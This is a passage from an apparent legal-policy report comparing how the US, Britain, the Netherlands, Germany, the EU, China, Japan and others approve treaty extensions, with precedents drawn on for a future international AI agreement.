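Neither route guarantees that an agreement will last. Congress can override the domestic effect of either a treaty or an earlier statute. Presidents also claim the power to withdraw from both kinds of agreement without a vote. Some scholars think leaving an agreement should require as much legislative approval as joining it, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

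Hathaway's argument that statutes can make commitments more reliable therefore depends on what Congress writes into them. The 1994 act approving American membership of the World Trade Organization, for example, provides that Congress's approval ends "if, and only if" a joint resolution to that effect becomes law, which arguably prevents the president from withdrawing on his or her own. Congress could put a similar rule in a statute approving an AI agreement, to protect an extension from a later president who wanted to leave. Under international law, though, the other parties could probably still treat that president's withdrawal notice as valid.

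A president can conclude an executive agreement without first showing it to Congress. To limit this secrecy, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the executive to send Congress the text of each agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. Since September 2023, amended rules have required monthly reports that include the texts of new agreements and the legal authority for them. The State Department must also publish most agreements within 120 days of their entry into force.

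An exchange of notes that makes a binding extension is an international agreement, so these duties apply to it. The amended act also covers some non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, which might include parallel statements like those of 1977. It excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which would be a significant gap if those bodies monitor an AI agreement. The act does not give Congress a vote, and members might not see the text of an extension until after it has taken effect.

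## When other countries' parliaments have to vote again

An AI agreement would probably need parties well beyond the United States and Russia, and each would have its own rules on who must approve an extension. Whether a parliament must vote again usually depends on whether the treaty contains an extension clause and whether the extension takes the form of a new agreement that states must ratify. The Netherlands is unusual in having a statutory rule specifically for extensions. In most other countries, lawyers have to work out the answer from general rules on approving and amending treaties, and from what governments have done before.

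### Britain: a chance to object

The British government makes treaties, and Parliament can object to them but does not have to approve them. Under Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must publish a treaty and lay a copy before Parliament. The government can then ratify it after 21 sitting days (days on which both Houses sit), unless either House has voted against ratification. This normally takes about five weeks, but a long summer recess can extend it to three months.

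If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can lay a statement explaining why the government still wants to go ahead. The Commons then has another 21 sitting days to object again, so it can block a treaty for as long as it keeps voting against it. The House of Lords can only require the minister to explain.

For extending a treaty, the definitions in section 25 matter more than the 21 days. The Act's definition of "treaty" excludes a decision made under a treaty, unless the decision amends or replaces all or part of that treaty. If an AI agreement let a council of its parties extend it, the British government could normally support the extension without laying anything before Parliament.

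An opponent could argue that every extension changes the end date and therefore amends the treaty. *Section 25*, the official explanatory note to this part of the Act, confirms that amendments count as treaties. Whether an extension is an amendment probably depends on the drafting. If the agreement ends on a certain date "unless the council extends it", a decision to extend applies the article without changing its text. If the council has to replace the date in the text, its decision looks much more like an amendment.

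Section 25 also defines ratification narrowly, as delivering either a formal instrument, such as one of ratification or accession, or a notice that domestic procedures are complete. An exchange of notes that takes effect immediately involves neither, so the 21-day rule does not apply to it, even though the notes are a treaty under the Act.

A British government would have had to lay the New START notes of 2021 before Parliament, because the confirming notes they required count as ratification in Britain. It would then have had to wait about five weeks before ratifying, unless it used the Act's procedure for exceptional cases, which lets a minister ratify first and lay the treaty afterwards.

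If a treaty has no extension clause, the parties need a new agreement to extend it, and Parliament's role again depends on that agreement's form. A protocol that requires ratification has to be laid before Parliament for 21 sitting days, but one that binds the parties on signature does not. An extension clause therefore makes less legal difference in Britain than in the United States, although it helps a government justify acting without Parliament.

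Members of Parliament have criticised the system for years. The outgoing chair of the Lords committee that examines treaties, opening a debate in March 2026, quoted a witness who had called the 2010 Act "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability", according to Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). The Act does not guarantee a debate, so the 21 days can pass without members discussing a treaty. Parliament can exert much more control through ordinary legislation, and in 2020 it passed a statute forbidding ministers to agree to one particular extension.

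### The Netherlands: an exemption that members can suspend

The Dutch parliament, the States General, must normally approve a treaty before it binds the country. It can approve expressly, through an act of parliament, or tacitly. Approval is tacit if, within 30 days of the government submitting the treaty, neither chamber nor a fifth of the members of either chamber asks for an act.

The Dutch approval act, published in Staatsblad's *Rijkswet goedkeuring en bekendmaking verdragen* (1994), exempts some treaties from approval altogether. Under Article 7(e), the exemption covers a treaty that concerns "de verlenging van een aflopend verdrag", the extension of an expiring treaty. It has several conditions:

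- The government must tell the States General in writing that it intends to extend the treaty.
- For 30 days after that, either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either chamber, can demand that the extension go to parliament for approval. The ministers who represent the Kingdom's Caribbean countries in The Hague can make the same demand if the treaty applies to their country.
- The exemption does not apply if the extension contains provisions that depart from the constitution.
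- The treaty must be "expiring". If it has already expired, there is nothing left to extend, and the government needs approval for a new treaty in the usual way.

The procedure is in regular use. In June 2025 the Dutch government notified the Senate that it intended to extend an agreement with Cyprus on emergency evacuations, made by exchange of notes in August 2024. Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van ter stilzwijgende goedkeuring voorgelegde verdragen* (2025), the Senate's running list of such cases, states that 15 senators or 30 members of the lower house can demand approval. An earlier government list of treaties that needed no parliamentary approval, Officiële bekendmakingen's *Overzicht van verdragen zonder vereiste van parlementaire goedkeuring* (2016), includes one extended by an exchange of letters.

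Article 7(e) applies even if the original treaty has no extension clause. Two governments can therefore agree on a protocol that only changes the treaty's end date, and the Dutch government can ratify it after 30 days' notice if nobody objects. Russia's law on treaties has no such exemption.

In the Netherlands, thirty members of the lower house can force the government to seek approval for a treaty, but a majority can then grant it, so the minority cannot block the treaty, as a minority can under the US Senate's two-thirds rule. The main risk is delay, because a demand for approval can turn a 30-day wait into months of work on a bill. The act lets the government apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, but if the treaty needs parliamentary approval, the government cannot provisionally apply provisions that depart from existing statutes.

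The exemption is less certain when governments combine an extension with other changes. Article 7(b) exempts agreements that implement an approved treaty, but only if they do so "exclusively". Article 7(e), which covers extensions, does not contain that word, so a government could argue that a treaty with a few adjustments still "concerns" extension. This argument would be hard to reconcile with the exemption's purpose, which is to spare parliament a second vote on obligations it has already approved. A cautious government would submit the adjustments for approval.

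The Dutch government must also inform the States General in writing if it wants to let a treaty expire while another party wants to continue it (Article 9(3)). Members cannot force the government to extend the treaty, but they can put pressure on the minister. Few countries have a comparable rule, even though letting an AI agreement lapse could matter as much as prolonging it.

A Dutch state commission on the constitution thought that the approval act made too large an exception to the principle that important treaties need democratic approval. In 2011 the cabinet replied that the act strikes an adequate balance between effective diplomacy and parliamentary influence, and that only a few exceptional cases are exempt from approval. A parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen quotes the exchange. The cabinet's argument is the stronger one for extensions, because a fifth of the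 members of either chamber can lift the exemption.

### Germany: staying within the approved programme

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires parliament to approve a treaty by federal law if it regulates the country's political relations or deals with matters of federal legislation. An AI agreement that restricted companies would almost certainly meet the second condition. This law, known as the consent act, authorises the government to ratify the treaty and gives it effect in German law.

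Germany's Basic Law has no rule on extending treaties. The closest guidance comes from a dispute about the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). At its 1999 summit in Washington, NATO adopted a new Strategic Concept that prepared the alliance for military operations beyond the defence of its own members. The German government agreed to it without asking the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. According to *Merely a Landmark or a Change of Course*, an article about the hearing in the dispute, a small opposition party, the Party of Democratic Socialism, argued that the new Concept had changed the NATO treaty in substance and therefore needed parliament's consent under Article 59(2).

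Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2001), rejected the claim. It held that the Strategic Concept was not a treaty, whether formal or implied. The government could take part in developing a system of collective security without separate consent from the Bundestag, as long as this did not amend the existing treaty. However, the government may not go beyond the authorisation in the consent act, because doing so violates the Bundestag's right to take part in foreign policy. The alliance also may not abandon its purpose of preserving peace.

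These limits have been wide in practice. In 2007 opponents of Germany's role in the international force in Afghanistan claimed that NATO had developed beyond what parliament had authorised. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected their applications as unfounded.

The NATO ruling supports advance consent to an extension clause, since a government that uses the clause within its limits carries out the programme the Bundestag approved. The argument for advance consent is stronger than the one that won the government its case in 2001, because members can read the clause before they vote, whereas the 1949 NATO treaty did not mention a new Strategic Concept.

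There are two reasons for caution. NATO belongs to a special category in the Basic Law, systems of mutual collective security, and an AI agreement might not fall into that category. The Strategic Concept also was not itself legally binding, whereas an extension commits Germany to legal obligations for more years.

A later ruling was stricter. The EU's Lisbon Treaty contains clauses that let governments switch some decisions from unanimity to majority voting without a new treaty. In 2009 the constitutional court held that the German government could not agree to use the most important of these clauses until parliament had passed a law, even though parliament had already approved the treaty that contained them. The court's reasoning concerned the transfer of powers to the EU, so it does not apply directly to an agreement between states. But the ruling shows that parliament's approval of a treaty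 does not always authorise the government to use every clause in it without further approval. A clause that let a joint body both extend an agreement and change its obligations would be more open to legal challenge than one that covered only duration.

Without an extension clause, the German government will probably need a new consent act. An agreement that moves the end date changes the treaty's terms, and it deals with the same matters of federal legislation that made the first act necessary. The Federal Foreign Office's guidelines on handling treaties, the *Richtlinien für die Behandlung völkerrechtlicher Verträge* (2021), which German ministries also use, are administrative and cannot remove the need for a law that the constitution requires.

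The 2001 ruling drew criticism for weakening parliament. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, an article in the German Law Journal, linked it to a decision less than a week earlier on sending troops to Afghanistan. The chancellor had tied that deployment to a vote of confidence, which the article argued had denied the Bundestag a serious debate. The same objection applies to extending a treaty without a new vote. The Bundestag can protect itself in advance by writing limits into the consent act, because the court judges the government's actions against what that act authorises.

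### The European Union: ministers decide, parliament is informed

The EU can make treaties in its own right. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides whether to sign and conclude an agreement. It also needs the European Parliament's consent for the most important categories, including agreements with significant budgetary effects and agreements on subjects where Parliament shares the power to legislate. One such subject is the internal market, the main legal basis of the EU's AI Act.

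Two paragraphs of the article make later decisions easier:

- **Article 218(7)** lets the Council, when it concludes an agreement, authorise the EU's negotiator to approve later modifications. The agreement must provide for a simplified procedure or for a body that can adopt them, and the Council can attach conditions. The negotiator is usually the European Commission, the EU's executive.
- **Article 218(9)** applies when a joint body set up by an agreement is about to adopt a decision with legal effects. The Council sets the position that the EU's representatives will take, on a proposal from the Commission in most cases.

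Neither paragraph requires Parliament's consent. Article 218(10) entitles Parliament to full information at every stage, but Parliament cannot vote down an extension. Its influence comes earlier, when it consents to the agreement and its extension clause.

When a joint body extends an agreement, the EU normally follows Article 218(9), so the Council decides each time. The Council could instead use Article 218(7) to authorise the Commission in advance to agree to extensions, perhaps up to a maximum length. If the agreement has no extension clause, the EU has to conclude a new agreement, and Parliament has to consent again if the subject requires it.

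### The Cotonou Agreement: four years of transitional measures

The EU and nearly 80 African, Caribbean and Pacific states used a joint body in this way to prolong the Cotonou Agreement, a treaty on trade, aid and political cooperation. They signed it in June 2000 for a 20-year term starting on 1 March 2000. Every EU member state and at least two-thirds of the other signatories had to ratify it, and it entered into force only in April 2003.

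The Cotonou Agreement was due to end in February 2020, before its successor was ready. Article 95(4) required the parties to start negotiating 18 months before the end, and let a joint council of ministers adopt "any transitional measures that may be required" until a new agreement came into force. The ministers delegated this power to a committee of ambassadors. In December 2019 the committee extended the agreement's provisions until the end of 2020. It later moved the date to November 2021, then to June 2022 and June 2023, and further measures covered the remaining months until the successor, the Samoa Agreement, began to apply provisionally on 1 January 2024.

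The ambassadors added almost four years to a 20-year treaty without a ratification vote in any national parliament. If the parties had instead used a protocol with the same conditions for entry into force as the original, and ratification had taken as long as it did after 2000, the agreement would have lapsed long before the protocol took effect.

Article 95(4) was an adequate legal basis, since keeping the old rules in place is the most obvious measure for a gap between two treaties, and all the parties accepted it. But the article did not limit how long a transition could last, and each decision made the next one easier. Negotiators had finished the Samoa text in 2021, but Hungary held up the EU's signature, and the parties signed only in November 2023. A legislator who had approved a 20-year treaty could fairly complain that a power meant to bridge a short gap could now keep the old rules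 in place for as long as one government held up the new treaty.

### The energy title of the UK–EU trade agreement

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement has governed most trade between Britain and the EU since January 2021. The European Parliament consented to it that April by 660 votes to 5, with 32 abstentions. Most of the agreement has no end date, but Article 331 provided that the energy rules in Title VIII would stop applying on 30 June 2026.

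The article gave the Partnership Council, a joint body with one chair from each side, the power to extend the energy title. The first extension could last until 31 March 2027. After that, the Partnership Council could extend the title for one year at a time, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1295* (2025). There is no limit on the number of extensions.

The clause had a drafting fault. It allowed the council to decide on the first extension between 1 July and 31 December 2026, but the title would already have expired on 30 June. If the council had followed the wording, the energy rules would have lapsed at least briefly, and possibly for months.

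The Partnership Council (2025) solved this on 19 June 2025, more than a year before the deadline. It first interpreted Article 331(2) as allowing it to decide before 1 July 2026, as long as the extension took effect only on that day. In the same decision, it extended the title to 31 March 2027 because, it said, a gap would create uncertainty for trade and investment in energy.

This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the text, which specifies when the council's power begins. But the agreement allows the council to interpret its provisions, and the two sides agreed on the reading, so nobody with standing to object had a reason to do so. In a treaty with more parties, one that opposed the extension could have challenged the decision as an amendment disguised as an interpretation.

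#### How each side approved the extension

On the EU side, the European Commission (2025) proposed that the Council endorse both the interpretation and the extension. EU ministers set the position, and the representatives then adopted it. National parliaments did not have to ratify anything, and the European Parliament did not have to consent.

The British government submitted an explanatory memorandum to Parliament on 14 July, after the Partnership Council had adopted the decision by written procedure on 19 June. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on a UK/EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement Governance Document* (2025) cites only articles of the trade agreement as the legal basis and describes the extension as making no "substantive change" to the energy title. That description fits section 25 of the 2010 Act, under which a decision that amended the agreement would have counted as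 a treaty.

Parliament had some warning, because the two governments had announced the extension at a summit on 19 May 2025 as part of a wider package, in which Britain also agreed to keep its waters open to EU fishing boats until June 2038. The energy provisions and the first fishing arrangements were both originally due to end on 30 June 2026, which gave each side something to bargain with. Governments still demanded concessions for agreeing to an extension, even though the procedure was easy.

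In the *Trade and Cooperation Agreement Partnership Council Declaration number 1 for 2025* (2025), the two sides also said they wanted to continue the energy rules "on a continuous basis" through successive decisions under Article 331(2). The declaration is political, and either side can still refuse the next extension, in which case the energy title would lapse.

They have since acted on it in a second energy decision, which the Cabinet Office published on 20 November 2026 in *Trade and Cooperation Agreement Partnership Council Decision number 1 for 2026* (2026). The European Commission, in its list of the Partnership Council's decisions, describes it as again interpreting Article 331(2) and extending the energy provisions. Another interpretation was needed because the fault in the clause recurs each year. The title would have ended on 31 March 2027, one day before the next period for a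 decision opens.

The same list shows how a clause can cap extensions. The trade agreement gave Britain an interim period in which it did not have to delete certain airline passenger data after people left the country. The Partnership Council extended this period in 2021 and again in 2022, and the title of the second decision includes the words "second and last extension". A legislature that approved that clause could work out the longest possible delay, but it could not do so for the energy title, because annual extensions can continue indefinitely.

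### When EU member states must ratify as well

Britain and the EU could extend the energy title so easily partly because the EU had concluded the trade agreement without its member states as parties. Many other EU agreements are "mixed agreements", which the EU and its 27 member states all join because they cover some matters that belong to the EU and others that the member states have kept. Each member state then ratifies the agreement under its own constitution, which in Belgium can require votes in regional parliaments too.

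An AI agreement that covered military or intelligence systems would probably be mixed, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU could perhaps conclude an agreement about commercial products on its own, although member states often press to join for political reasons.

Past mixed agreements illustrate the risk. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but eight years later several member states had still not ratified it. In April 2016 Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum, and the Netherlands ratified it only in 2017, after EU leaders adopted a decision to address Dutch concerns.

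If a mixed AI agreement had no extension clause, a protocol to prolong it would normally have to go through all these national procedures again. One slow parliament could stop the protocol from entering into force. Parties could apply it provisionally, as the EU and Canada did, but some constitutions restrict this. The extension would also depend on an arrangement that a national government might end after a defeat at home.

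The Cotonou Agreement was also mixed, and its joint body removed the need for national ratification, but governments still had to agree. When a decision involves powers that the member states have kept, they generally have to reach a common position with the EU, so a single government may be able to block an extension even though its parliament never votes. National law may also require a minister to consult parliament first. An extension clause in a mixed agreement therefore replaces 27 ratifications with negotiations among 27 governments, which is much faster but does not guarantee an extension.

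### China: the same procedure as for the original

China's main statute on the subject is its 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. This body of about 170 members acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. Article 7 lists the kinds of agreement that need its decision, including political treaties such as those on peace and friendship, treaties on borders or extradition, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and agreements that the parties have made subject to ratification. China's president then ratifies the treaty based on the committee's decision.

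Agreements outside this list may need only the approval of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, and some need neither ratification nor approval. In 2022 the State Council added detailed rules on how ministries prepare treaties and submit them for approval. The rules took effect on 1 January 2023.

The 1990 law has no separate rule on extension. Under Article 19, amending a treaty, ending it or withdrawing from it follows the same procedure as concluding it. If the original treaty has no extension clause, a protocol that changes its end date is most naturally read as an amendment, so the protocol would go to the Standing Committee if the committee ratified the treaty. If the parties made the protocol subject to ratification, the committee would have to decide on it under Article 7, whether or not it counted as an amendment.

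An extension clause appears to avoid a new vote. In July 2001 China and Russia signed a 20-year treaty of friendship, which would then renew for five years at a time unless one of them gave notice a year before the end of a term. Neither did, so no new agreement was necessary, and in June 2021 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin announced in a joint statement that the treaty would continue. That renewal was automatic. A clause that required the governments to decide to extend would leave more room for argument, though it could still be defended on the same ground, that parliament consented to the extension in advance when it approved the treaty.

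Government-level agreements are easier to extend. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it repeatedly. After two short extensions had run out, they used a protocol in December 2024 to amend the agreement and extend it for five years. Neither the US Congress nor the National People's Congress had to approve the protocol. An AI agreement limited to shared research could follow that model, but binding limits on development would more likely count as political or require changes to Chinese law.

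The difference matters more for timing than for the outcome. The Communist Party leads both the Standing Committee and the government, so the committee is very unlikely to reject an extension that the leadership has already accepted. The committee normally meets every two months, and the other countries should mainly allow for that schedule.

### Japan: the 1974 criteria

Article 73 of Japan's constitution lets the cabinet conclude treaties but requires the approval of the Diet, the national parliament, before or, in some circumstances, after they are made. Taken literally, this would send every small agreement to the Diet. Governments have instead relied on criteria that the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, presented to a parliamentary committee in February 1974. Under these criteria, an agreement needs Diet approval if it meets any of the following conditions:

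1. It involves matters of legislation, because Japan would have to pass a new law or keep an existing one in force.
2. It creates financial obligations beyond those that the budget or existing laws already allow.
3. It is politically important, in that it sets out basic relations between states, and the parties have therefore made it subject to ratification.

The cabinet can conclude other agreements on its own authority, including those that carry out a treaty the Diet has approved. Extending a treaty under its extension clause falls into this category, since the Diet has already approved the clause.

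Two of Japan's agreements with the United States show how a clause that continues a treaty automatically can avoid a new vote in parliament. The 1988 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation had a first term of 30 years and would then continue unless either side ended it on six months' notice. The first term ended in July 2018, and the agreement continued without a vote in the Diet, despite public debate about Japan's stock of plutonium. The agreement on sharing the cost of American forces in Japan had no such clause and was due to expire in March 2021. The two governments signed a protocol to extend it for one year, which Japan's government had to submit to the Diet, and the Diet approved it.

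The first criterion would probably apply to extending an AI agreement that has no extension clause. If Japan had passed a law to enforce limits on companies, extending the agreement would oblige it to keep that law in force. Even a two-year extension would then need approval for the same reason as a new treaty.

A vote in the Diet is less of a threat than one in the US Senate. Approval requires a simple majority, and the lower house prevails if the upper house rejects a treaty and the two cannot agree, or if the upper house takes no action for 30 days. A government with a majority in the lower house can therefore secure approval if it starts early enough. The criteria come from a minister's statement, so they have a weaker status than a statute, but successive governments have followed them for more than 50 years.

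### The systems compared

Article 53 of the French constitution and Article 60 of the South Korean constitution list the kinds of treaty that need parliament's approval, including those that affect legislation or public finances. India has no general requirement for its parliament to approve treaties, so the cabinet decides, but parliament must pass any law needed to carry them out.

| System | Extension under a clause in the treaty | Extension without a clause | What the law provides on extension |
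|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Normally no parliamentary step, unless the extension must be ratified or amends the treaty | 21 sitting days for objections if the new agreement must be ratified | **Silent on extension.** The 2010 Act covers decisions made under treaties, and amendments |
| Netherlands | Written notice and 30 days, with a vote if a chamber or a fifth of its members demands approval; automatic renewal may need no notice | The same notice and 30 days | **Express rule** in Articles 7(e) and 9 of the approval act |
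| Germany | Probably no new law if the government stays within the consent act | New consent act if the treaty falls under Article 59(2) | **Silent.** Court rulings and practice guide |
| European Union | Council sets the EU's position; Parliament is informed | New agreement, with Parliament's consent for major categories and national ratification if mixed | **Silent on extension.** Article 218(7) and (9) cover simplified changes and joint bodies |
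| China | Probably no new decision by the Standing Committee | Probably the same procedure as for the original | **Silent** in the 1990 law. Practice guides, with Article 19 on amendments as the nearest rule |
| Japan | No Diet vote if the extension stays within the approved treaty | Diet approval if any of the 1974 criteria applies | **Silent.** The 1974 criteria and practice guide |
| France | Normally no new act of parliament | New act if the extension falls within Article 53 | **Silent.** Practice guides |
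| South Korea | Normally no new consent from the National Assembly | New consent if the extension falls within Article 60 | **Silent.** Practice guides |
| India | No parliamentary vote | No vote on the agreement, but legislation if domestic law must change | **Silent.** Cabinet practice guides |

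## How legislatures take the extension decision back

A legislature that has approved an extension clause can still make the government ask before using it, or forbid its use. Legislatures have done this through promises, conditions, budgets and statutes. Some constitutions require a vote even if the treaty allows extension without one.

### The 1949 promise on new NATO members

The North Atlantic Treaty did not specify who would decide for the United States on inviting new members. On 26 April 1949, the day before testifying in the Senate, Secretary of State Dean Acheson telephoned President Truman about this. Acheson expected senators to worry that the alliance could draw the country into defending states such as Spain. A State Department (1949) memorandum records that they agreed the president would treat each admission as a new treaty requiring the Senate's consent.

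Acheson deliberately kept the promise narrow. He did not want senators to claim a vote on military action under Article V, the treaty's mutual defence commitment, because he thought this would infringe the president's powers as commander-in-chief.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg pointed out that Truman's word protected the Senate only "up to 1952", while the treaty would run for at least 20 years. Acheson replied that presidents accept a predecessor's statement about a treaty as coming from the office itself. The Senate then approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13 without turning the promise into a formal condition.

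Later presidents submitted every NATO enlargement up to 2009 to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO Enlargement* (2010), and did the same for Finland and Sweden in 2022. In 1998 the Senate also wrote the requirement that it consent to new members into its resolution approving Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

However, the promise covered only new members. When East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, governments treated the united country as the existing member, so the Senate had no accession protocol to vote on. A president's promise to hold a vote on any treaty extension could have a similar gap, because the president could let the treaty expire and pledge in a political statement to keep to its limits.

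### The 1997 condition on missile defence

The Senate used a formal condition in its dispute with President Clinton over which former Soviet states could join the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Majority Leader Trent Lott told the Senate that attempts to settle the matter through ordinary bills had ended in "filibusters and veto threats" (Congressional Record (1997)). A president cannot veto a resolution consenting to a treaty, so he can only accept its conditions or give up the treaty.

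Republican senators therefore chose an agreement that Clinton wanted, the Flank Document, which adjusted the limits on tanks and other equipment that Russia could keep near its borders. Condition 9 of the Senate's resolution required Clinton to certify that he would submit to the Senate any agreement adding countries to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or changing its geographic scope. The Senate adopted the resolution by 100 votes to none on 14 May 1997, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67*.

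Clinton gave the promise the same day, but in a message released by the White House (1997) he objected that the condition was "substantively unrelated" to the Flank Document and could not change how the Constitution divides authority. The first objection had some legal support. *The Senate Role in Treaty Ratification* (1983) cites a draft statement of American law that requires a condition to have a plausible relation to the treaty's content or implementation. Condition 9 hardly met that test, but Clinton complied, so no court had to decide.

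The promise stopped the change without a vote against it. The administration planned to submit the agreement on former Soviet states together with a protocol extending the deadline for the START II cuts, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate never gave its consent.

In the same resolution, the Senate required Clinton to resist changes to American obligations but allowed him to accept one that was "solely an extension of the period of provisional application", according to his certification to Congress (White House (1997)).

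A condition on the treaty that contains the extension clause would have a firmer legal basis than Condition 9, because it would obviously relate to that treaty. A 1929 treaty on arbitration between American states is a precedent. The Senate consented to it in 1935 on the understanding that each later agreement to arbitrate a particular dispute would need Senate approval, and President Roosevelt ratified it on that basis.

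### Withholding money

In May 2019 Senators Tom Cotton and John Cornyn introduced the *New START Treaty Improvement Act of 2019* (U.S. Senate, 2019), which would have barred the government from spending money to implement an extension of New START unless China signed the treaty and it covered all of Russia's nuclear forces. Because China was unwilling to join, the effect would have been similar to an outright ban on extension.

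The Senate bill died in the Foreign Relations Committee, according to LegiScan's *New START Treaty Improvement Act of 2019*. ProPublica's *H.R.2707* shows that a House version had six co-sponsors, all Republicans, and did not get past a subcommittee.

President Biden could have extended the treaty even if the bill had passed. The United States would then have remained bound by the warhead limits, which cost little to observe, but would have lacked the money for inspections and data exchanges, which require staff and travel. A similar ban on funding an AI agreement would probably disrupt monitoring first and leave the restrictions legally binding.

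Supporters of New START tried to use the budget too. In July 2019 the House voted 236 to 189 for an amendment that backed a five-year extension (Isaacs, *Key House Votes on H.R. 2500 Fiscal Year 2020 National Defense Authorization*, 2019). It would also have barred the use of defence funds to leave the treaty unless Russia was in material breach. The Senate had no similar provision. In the final bill, negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2019).

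In 1976, Senator Dick Clark proposed a way for the Senate to control funding for executive agreements without the House or the president. The Senate could have declared, by simple resolution, that such an agreement was really a treaty. Any senator could then have objected to considering a bill that funded the agreement until the Senate had consented to it as a treaty. Clark explained at a hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1977), that the plan relied on the Senate's power to set its own rules. The Senate did not adopt the proposal.

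### Britain's 2020 ban

Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020, but most EU rules continued to apply during a transition that was due to end on 31 December. Article 132 of the withdrawal agreement let a joint committee extend the transition once, by up to two years, if it decided before 1 July. No national parliament had to ratify the decision.

Before the transition began, Parliament provided in section 33 of the European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020 that ministers "may not agree in the Joint Committee to an extension". The extension clause stayed in the treaty, but the British government could not use it unless Parliament changed the law.

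The government itself had asked for the ban. Its earlier bill, from October 2019, would have allowed an extension if the House of Commons approved. Boris Johnson then won an 80-seat majority on a promise not to extend, and his government replaced the vote with a prohibition. The ban therefore did more to show the EU that Johnson was serious than to protect Parliament from him. With that majority, the government could probably have repealed it within days.

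Two months after the act became law, the pandemic disrupted the negotiations on a trade agreement. Opposition parties and the Scottish government called for more time, but the government let the July deadline for extending the transition pass. Negotiators finished the agreement on 24 December, and Parliament passed an act to implement it in a single day, 30 December. The ban on extension had left members almost no time to examine the treaty that replaced the transition.

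Congress has used a less absolute kind of statute, which allows extension but lets the legislature set the terms. Under its 1976 fisheries act, agreements letting foreign vessels fish in American waters could not be "renewed, extended, or amended" unless they met conditions in the act. Congress later approved several extensions by statute, including one with South Korea in 1987.

### The Philippine vote on American bases

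The Philippine constitution of 1987 required a new treaty if American bases were to stay after the existing agreement expired in 1991. Article XVIII, section 25 bans foreign bases, troops and facilities "except under a treaty duly concurred in by the Senate", according to the Inquirer's *In the know* (2013). The two governments could not meet this requirement with an exchange of notes. Congress can also demand a referendum on the treaty.

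President Corazon Aquino's government negotiated a treaty that would have let the US Navy stay at Subic Bay for ten more years. On 16 September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 11. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, so eight opponents would have been enough to block it.

David suggests in *Salonga and the Senate that said no* that American pressure was so strong that even a slight delay might have changed the result. This seems doubtful, because five of the twelve opponents would have had to change sides. Simbulan, who worked in the Senate at the time, attributes the result to a step-by-step strategy by a broad movement against nuclear weapons and the bases (*The Historic Senate Vote of 16 September 1991*, 2018).

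Aquino considered getting round the vote with a referendum, which the treaty's opponents thought unconstitutional, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Building US-Philippine Ties On More Than Military Bases*. A month after the vote, Senator Wigberto Tañada gave a speech whose title called for a plan to "Implement, Not Reverse" the decision (Philippine Senate (1991)). The last American ship left Subic in November 1992.

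The constitutional clause was written to guarantee a vote, but it did not stop a later agreement from taking effect without one. In 1999 the Senate approved an agreement on visiting American forces by 18 votes to 5, according to the Inquirer's *What Went Before*. In 2014 the government gave American forces access to Philippine bases through an executive agreement, which would last ten years and then continue automatically until one side ended it. Tañada and Rene Saguisag, who had both voted against the 1991 treaty, challenged the agreement in court. The Philippine Supreme Court upheld it in 2016 because it implemented treaties that the Senate had already approved, in effect treating those approvals as a form of advance consent.

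### Why Congress cannot keep a simple veto

Congress used to have an easier way to control powers it had given to the executive. Many statutes let one house cancel an executive decision by passing a resolution, called a legislative veto. In 1975 the House of Representatives used one to order the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former student whom the immigration service had allowed to stay.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled the one-house legislative veto unconstitutional. The Court held that such action required "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*. Courts have also rejected vetoes by committees and by both houses acting without the president.

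If Congress approves an AI agreement by statute, it cannot let either house block an extension by resolution. The Senate's consent to treaties is different because the Constitution gives that power to the Senate alone, as the Court recognised in *Chadha*. The Senate can still make its consent to a treaty conditional on a two-thirds vote for any extension.

*Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (Trout, 2026) examines the tools Congress still has, such as reporting requirements, waiting periods and faster procedures for passing laws. Under a waiting period, the president might have to send Congress a proposed extension 90 days before agreeing to it. Congress could pass a joint resolution against the extension in that time, but the president could veto the resolution. Opponents would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto, or 67 senators and 290 representatives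 if everyone votes.

Until 1985, the law on national emergencies let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote of 248 to 181 fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

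A president may also ignore a waiting period. In the 2019 defence act, Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other parties' territory. The Trump administration ignored this requirement on the Justice Department's advice.

According to the Department of Justice, the secretaries of state and defense told congressional leaders of the decision to withdraw on 22 May 2020, the day the United States announced it. Had the government waited the full 120 days after telling Congress, the treaty's six-month notice period would have run into March 2021, and President Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal. Instead, the withdrawal became final in November 2020.

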